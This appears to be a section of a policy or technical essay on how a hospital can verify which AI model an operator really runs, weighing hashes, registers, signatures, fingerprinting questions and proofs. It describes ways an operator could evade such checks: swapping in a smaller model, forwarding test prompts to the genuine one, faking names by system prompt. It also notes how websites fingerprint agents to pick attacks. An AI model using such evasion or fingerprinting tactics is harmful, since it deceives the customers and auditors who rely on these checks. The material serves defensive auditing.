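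An easy check can separate some of these cases. Wang and colleagues compared the number of prompt tokens each provider reported with their own count for the same message. A steady surplus in the provider's count suggests that it adds a hidden system prompt. Five of the nine endpoints they examined showed such a surplus. The text-based test MET rejected all five and another test, RUT, rejected four, so those rejections can't by themselves show that anyone changed the weights. The hospital's contract forbids hidden instructions, so a hidden prompt would still be a breach, but of a different term.

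The hospital should also make sure the failure isn't an accident of sampling. *API-TAIL* sets a useful standard by requiring its verdict on an honest endpoint to stay the same in at least 16 of 20 repetitions with fresh calibration data. The hospital should then switch to a method that would fail for different reasons, such as rerunning signed summaries from the same days.

The hospital should then ask the operator. Brundage and colleagues would give audited companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. The June 2026 draft of the GSA clause included a similar process for breaches of its neutrality rules, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes. Before charging a contractor termination costs, the government had to give specific written notice, disclose enough for the contractor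 to understand the finding, and allow time to fix the problem. An operator shown the dates, settings and results can often find a forgotten routing rule in an afternoon. The hospital might hold back a few of its test questions, so that the operator can't simply fix its answers to the ones it has seen.

Patients shouldn't have to wait for the outcome. The final GSA clause lets the government suspend use at any time, and a hospital contract can likewise let the hospital suspend use without alleging fault. The notice to the operator would then read: "Between 3 and 17 June, 41 of 299 summaries did not match Heron 70B in the agreed configuration. We have paused the service and ask for your records for those requests."

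## Where the comparison with proving a person's identity breaks

The hospital can suspend a service whose summaries don't match Heron 70B, but it can't use NIST's identity levels to grade that finding. In its proofing rules, NIST uses "subject" and "person" only for human beings, not organisations or things. Identity proofing also relies on facts about people that aren't true of models. A person has one body, appears in some office's records, stays the same person over the years, and usually wants to keep their password secret.

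### Exact copies

NIST's first step, resolution, must identify one unique person among those a provider serves. The highest level also requires the applicant to appear in person. Both requirements work because nobody can be in two places at once. If two people present Ruth's licence in different cities on the same morning, at least one of them is an impostor.

Heron's weights take up 140 gigabytes, which an operator can copy in about two minutes over a ten-gigabit connection. Both copies are Heron, so two operators can truthfully present the same hash at the same time. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article about liability for AI agents, adds that AIs can split and merge, and that a "single" agent often consists of several instances running on different models.

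This partly helps the hospital. It doesn't mind which copy of Heron writes its summaries as long as the copy is exact, and it can run its own copy to check the operator's work. But an operator can keep a perfect copy on disk and run something else for the hospital, so evidence about one copy doesn't prove anything about another.

The best fix is to identify the running instance as well as the model. *AI Identity* (2026), a paper on identity standards for AI agents, distinguishes the trained model from the "workload", the process running on a particular machine under a particular cloud account. A key that a protected environment generates for itself belongs to one such process. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes a system of identities for autonomous agents, similarly points out that cloning a model does not give someone another agent's private key.

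The key shows that one copy is running here, but doesn't rule out copies elsewhere. That is enough for the hospital, but not for a regulator that has ordered a developer to withdraw a model, or for a developer whose weights have been stolen. For these cases, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that verifiers check that permitted activities explain all large-scale use of AI hardware, instead of searching for copies. This might expose a large undeclared service, but a single copy on one rented server would be too small for it to cover.

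### The missing passport office

Even at IAL1, the lowest proofing level, NIST requires the provider to check the applicant's details and government identifier against an authoritative or credible source, such as the records of the state office that issued Ruth's licence.

The developer is a natural authority on which files a model's name refers to, because "Heron 70B, version 2" means whichever files the developer released under that name. But the hospital has no public record that would stop the developer from giving different hashes to different customers, and no check that the party calling itself the developer really is the developer. A passport office would provide both. The developer is a poor authority on lineage because it may want to hide a parent model.

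The EU keeps or plans several records that resemble a register of models. *Article 71* of the AI Act describes a mostly public database in which providers of high-risk AI systems enter their own details. *Annex VIII* requires them to give a trade name and any "additional unambiguous reference" that makes the system traceable. A provider could enter a hash there, but the annex doesn't require one, and the entry describes a whole system, such as a program for managing workers, not the model inside it.

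It is also unclear when registration starts. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* reports that the 2026 amendments appear to have delayed it until the second half of 2027, but left unchanged a separate article that may still require it from 2 August 2026.

*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold. It doesn't require the list to include hashes.

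The EU's *Model Documentation Form* does have a field for "model authenticity". The form is part of a code of practice that developers can sign to help meet the Act's transparency duties. Developers enter, "where available", a hash if they distribute the files or the service's address if they only host the model. An address is weak evidence of which model is running, because whoever runs the service can change the model behind it. The form marks this field for EU and national authorities, not for companies that build on the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Transparency Chapter*, authorities receive the information only when they ask for it. Many free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, so Heron's developer might never fill in the form. Even if it did, the hospital would have no right to see the hash.

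Proposals for fuller registers mostly serve governments. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) recommend in *AI Model Registries* that developers register their most capable models before deployment and review the entries twice a year. Business customers would have to confirm that a model is registered, and developers that failed to comply would pay a share of their annual turnover. The proposal's summary lists eleven kinds of information, including the number of parameters, the computing power used in training and test results, but no hash of the weights. Developers could group models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable ones. An operator serving Heron 8B as Heron 70B might pass a customer's check, since both could belong to the same registered family.

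A register that served the hospital could be much shorter. It would need the developer's legal name, the exact release, its hash, the date and a signature, kept in a log from which nobody can remove entries. The registrar would only have to confirm who was registering and make any conflicting entry visible, without inspecting the weights.

Such a register should also cover intermediaries. McKernon and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration registers companies that repackage and relabel drugs as well as those that make them. Companies that quantize or fine-tune models have a similar role, and the entry for each modified model could point to the release it was made from.

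### Proving the developer instead

Proving who the developer is may be easier than building a register of models, because company registers already exist. *How to Count AIs* compares the checks made by lenders and web browsers. A lender may ask for notarised documents, a board resolution or a meeting before accepting that someone speaks for a company. A browser checks a site's identity within a fraction of a second by following a chain of certificates to an authority it trusts. The article proposes combining the two practices for AI agents in an "A-corp", a legal entity that acts through cryptographic keys.

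Heron's developer could use the same combination:

1. A certificate authority confirms in a company register that the developer exists.
2. It confirms that a particular employee may act for the company, and proves that employee's identity.
3. It issues a certificate linking the company to a signing key.
4. The developer signs each release with that key, and the hospital checks the signature.

NIST's proofing levels apply directly to the second step, because it is the only one that concerns a human being. The hospital would then know which company vouches for the files and whom to sue if the developer signed a false statement.

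A regulator might prefer to deal with companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers, not particular models. This would spare a regulator many arguments about whether two versions are the same model. The hospital would still have its problem, because it doubts the operator, and proof that the operator is a properly registered company doesn't show which weights it runs.

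Proposals to register AI agents have the same limit. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) reviews registration for both advanced models and autonomous agents. AI Frontiers, drawing on a workshop that Hadfield co-hosted in August 2026, recommends registration so that victims of harm can trace an agent to a responsible party. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by Werbach in which basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds its function, the company responsible for it, its access to data and its degree of autonomy. An operator could replace the model behind such an agent without making any of these entries incorrect.

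### No agreed boundary between one model and the next

Maria Lopez keeps her account when she marries and changes her name. If her documents no longer match, NIST allows a trusted referee to consider the case. The referee can connect the two names because she has used both.

*AI Identity* describes a model's identity as its weights, architecture and training history, and treats that identity as stable until someone retrains the model. Retraining changes the weights, but the developer may keep the same name. Nothing underlying the name persists through retraining in the way that a person persists over time.

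A hash gives a clear answer, but an 8-bit copy, or a file with one altered digit, counts as a different model. Accepting any model that is close enough to the previous one has the opposite problem, because small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a developer updates Heron every month, and each update changes a random 2% of its answers. Each version would be close to the one before, but after 24 updates only about 62% of the answers (0.98²⁴) would be untouched by any update.

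The best fix is to use the hash as the identity and list in the contract the few variations that count as equivalent. Every comparison should then be with the version the hospital tested, not last month's.

The EU's code of practice covers some of these changes. If someone fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a general-purpose model and becomes the provider of the modified model, the code limits their documentation duties to the modification. The *Model Documentation Form* also has a field for the model or models they started from, so it can cover merges. The form doesn't mention distillation, so the developer of a distilled model could plausibly answer "N/A". A regulator can use these answers to find out whom to question about a modified Heron, but they don't settle whether the result is still Heron.

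### Secrets that the operator can read

When Ruth logs in, she proves that she holds a secret. An operator can read the weights, instructions and any stored data of a model it runs, so a developer can't put a key in the weights that the operator could never find.

Giving each agent its own record doesn't solve this. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes a record containing the hash and version of an agent's model. In its example, a regulator permits only version 2.1, and an agent secretly running version 3.0-beta would show a mismatch. But an operator that writes its own record can leave "2.1" in it, so the mismatch would appear only if something beyond the operator's control measured the weights.

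The developer can keep a secret, however. It can train Heron to give an unusual fixed reply to an unusual phrase, and share a list of these phrases with the hospital. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) describes related methods, including one that uses constructed prompts to draw a preset answer from one model but not from others. An operator serving Heron 8B wouldn't know the reply to a phrase it had never seen.

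The operator would see the phrase as soon as the hospital used it, so each phrase works for only one test, like a one-time login code. The operator could also learn to recognise odd prompts and forward them to a genuine copy of Heron. A correct reply is therefore Tier 1 evidence, because it shows that the operator can reach Heron but not that Heron writes the summaries.

The better fix depends on who controls the machine. In a neutral data centre, the key can be stored in a chip. If the operator owns the building, the hospital should rely on a method that doesn't require the operator to hold a secret, such as rerunning signed responses.

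### Asking a model for its name

Although people generally know their own names, NIST does not take an applicant's word for them. A provider may let applicants state details missing from their documents, but it must then check those details against an outside source.

A model's answer to "What model are you?" depends on the text it learned from, any training its developer gave it about its name, and the operator's instructions. Any of these can be wrong. Yan and colleagues asked each of 25 models the question ten times through its programming interface and compared the answers with the model names in the requests.

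| Answer | Share of 250 responses |
|---|---|
| The exact model | 8.0% |
| The right generation or series | 12.8% |
| Only the right company or model family | 43.6% |
| A different model from the same company | 10.4% |
| A model from another company | 25.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "gpt-4o-mini" and Claude Sonnet 5 answered "GPT-5" all ten times each was asked. Yan and colleagues assumed that each service ran the model named in the request, so their figures can't be used to tell a mistaken answer from a substituted model. Still, if all 25 services were genuine, a checker who rejected every answer naming the wrong company would have been wrong a quarter of the time.

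A dishonest operator can add "You are Heron 70B" to a substitute model's system prompt, and the substitute will usually give that name when asked. An exact answer is therefore not evidence that the operator is honest.

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models with indirect questions, such as riddles, stories and pictures that led toward the model's name, its developer or the developer's country. Another model asked up to three follow-up questions, and a third judged the conversation. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. These figures measure how easily trick questions mislead a model, so they are weak evidence of how often models misidentify themselves in ordinary conversation.

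The rate also fell between neighbouring versions, from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers may have trained the newer versions more firmly on their identities. If so, a correct self-description may come from recent training and be no evidence of a model's ancestry.

An earlier study, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), found better results at the family level. It tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They named the right family in 314 of 320 trials but never gave the exact model name. The hospital needs to distinguish Heron 70B from Heron 8B, so even a reliable family name wouldn't help it.

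A developer can also prevent a model from naming itself. Some companies offer models anonymously on developer platforms, often before an official release. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) reports that users tried about 300 times to get such models to identify themselves and received no credible answer.

Questions unrelated to names work far better. Yan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with no right answer, such as which colour of the rainbow to pick. In 20 tries each, GPT-5.6-Luna always chose blue and DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose red. Ten such questions identified the correct model among the same 25 models 99.0% of the time on average.

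Yan and colleagues designed the test to show how a hostile website could present the questions as a routine check for robots, work out which model is behind a visiting agent, and choose an attack that suits it. A customer may therefore want a model's identity to be easy for them to prove but hard for strangers to discover.

A model's statement of its own name stays at Tier 0, like the name field in the response. A sudden change in the name it gives might justify a proper test, but it shouldn't count for or against the operator.

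### The tiers don't build on one another

Each NIST identity level includes the protections of the one below, so a service that requires IAL1 can safely accept a person whose identity is proved to IAL2. The working tiers for models are not cumulative in this way. An operator that signs Heron 8B's summaries as the work of Heron 70B meets the formal requirements of Tier 2, yet a Tier 1 behavioural test could detect the substitution.

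The next table compares what three kinds of evidence would catch. The last column assumes that the hospital requests proofs for randomly chosen responses that the operator has already signed.

| What went wrong | Behavioural test (Tier 1) | Operator's signature (Tier 2) | Zero-knowledge proofs (Tier 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer loads Heron 8B by mistake | Usually caught | Caught only if the software hashes the files it loads | Caught |
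| A gateway edits a few summaries on the way | Usually missed | Caught | Caught by the signature |
| The operator serves Heron 8B and takes no precautions against tests | Usually caught | Missed | Caught |
| The operator serves Heron 8B but answers test questions with Heron 70B | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The operator commits to Heron 8B under the name "Heron 70B" | Usually caught | Missed | Missed unless someone checks the commitment |

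Even the strongest method can miss a deception that a test needing few resources would find. The obvious correction is to make the tiers cumulative, so that a service has to pass a behavioural test before a signature can raise its deployment claim to Tier 2. But an honest operator with excellent records could fail that test because of an unusual but permitted setting, so a failure should lead to a rerun and not to an automatic downgrade.

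A more thorough change would replace the tiers with a profile that lists the parties whose honesty the claim depends on. For each piece of evidence, the checker writes down everyone who could make it misleading by lying. An operator's signature, contract and content credential together add only one entry, the operator.

Independent evidence changes which parties would have to cheat to deceive the hospital. A hardware report from a neutral data centre could be misleading if the chip maker or the data centre's owner cheated. If an outside laboratory also reruns a random sample, a large-scale substitution would usually stay hidden only if both the laboratory and one of those two cheated. Both arrangements are tier 3, but the profile shows that the second is harder to corrupt.

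Profiles also account for differences in whom people trust. A hospital may trust an American chip maker, while a foreign defence ministry may not. The same report could then be Tier 3 evidence for the hospital and much weaker evidence for the ministry, so a single number on a certificate would mislead one of them.

Profiles are harder to use than tiers when buying a service. A purchasing officer with twelve offers can ask for "Tier 3 or better", but can't easily rank an offer that depends on a chip maker against one that depends on a laboratory. Tiers are therefore useful for stating a requirement, and profiles for recording how a service met it. If a checker can keep only one, it should be the profile, because someone else can work out the tier from the profile but not the reverse.

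### Devices, workloads and chains of custody

Organisations already identify many things that aren't people, and three of these practices fit models better than identity proofing does.

| Practice | What it identifies | Claim it suits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity | One physical machine | Part of a deployment claim: where the model runs | What the machine is running |
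| Workload identity | One running program | Deployment | Which weights the program uses, unless something measures them |
| Chain of custody | Everyone who handled an item, and what they did to it | Artifact and lineage | Whether the handlers told the truth |

Unlike a model, a device is a single physical object, so its manufacturer can give each unit its own number or key and keep a record of it. McKernon and colleagues mention the US database of medical devices, which holds unique identifiers, product names, models and versions so that regulators can follow devices over their lifetime. Similarly, the secret key in a server's chip lets the hospital identify which machine answered, but the hospital still has to find out which model that machine had loaded.

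Workload identity comes closest to the hospital's deployment claim, because it concerns the program that is answering now. Its value depends on the conditions for receiving credentials. If the program only has to run on the right machine under the right account, an operator can change the weights and keep the credentials. If a key service releases the credentials only after hardware has measured the expected weights, the credentials are also evidence about the model. They also need protection from theft, since the TanStack attackers were able to sign malware with a stolen login token.

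The idea of a chain of custody comes from the handling of physical evidence, where each person who takes charge of an item signs for it. For AI, *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a bill of materials for every model a company deploys, which would record its training data, fine-tuning, software components and modifications. The company would also verify a hash of the weights.

The record matters most when the hash is supposed to change. If the operator only copies Heron's files, matching hashes show that the files are unchanged. If someone quantizes the model, the record has to give the hashes before and after, the method and the name of whoever did it. Unlike a person's identity file, the record can branch when two companies fine-tune the same model and join when someone merges the results. But one missing or false entry puts every later entry in doubt.

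The hospital could use custody records for the artifact and lineage claims, and workload credentials tied to measured weights for the deployment claim. It would need device identity to learn whether the machine belongs to a neutral data centre. Identity proofing, as NIST defines it, would apply only to the employees who sign for the developer and the operator.

### What still carries over

The hospital can keep the parts of NIST's method that grade each claim separately and set the required assurance level by the harm a false claim would do, because neither depends on the subject being human.

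The hospital can also judge evidence by NIST's three criteria: how carefully the issuer produced it, how well someone can validate it, and whether it can be tied to the party presenting it. A model's description on a download page does badly on all three, because anyone can write one and nothing ties it to a running service. A developer's signature on a release does well on the first two but can't show what an operator runs. A hardware report is easy to validate, but it is tied to the service only if the same environment signs the responses. The hospital can use these criteria to decide which kind of evidence to ask for next.

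NIST's guidelines also exclude the question of whether a person is suitable for a job or entitled to a benefit. An employer that has verified Ruth's identity still has to check separately that she is qualified to work as a pharmacist.

Proof of a model's identity is just as narrow. According to *Who Governs the Machine?*, tampering with training data can create harmful behaviour that standard tests don't detect. The resulting model would have a stable hash, and its developer could sign it in good faith. *AI Identity* notes that attackers can insert instructions or misuse a model's tools without changing the model.

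The hospital needs to know which model is running so that it can apply its test results to the service it buys. Suppose Heron left out an allergy in 4 of 1,000 trial summaries. If the hospital had perfect proof that the same model, in the same configuration, wrote the next 10,000 summaries for similar patients, it should expect about 40 to leave out an allergy.
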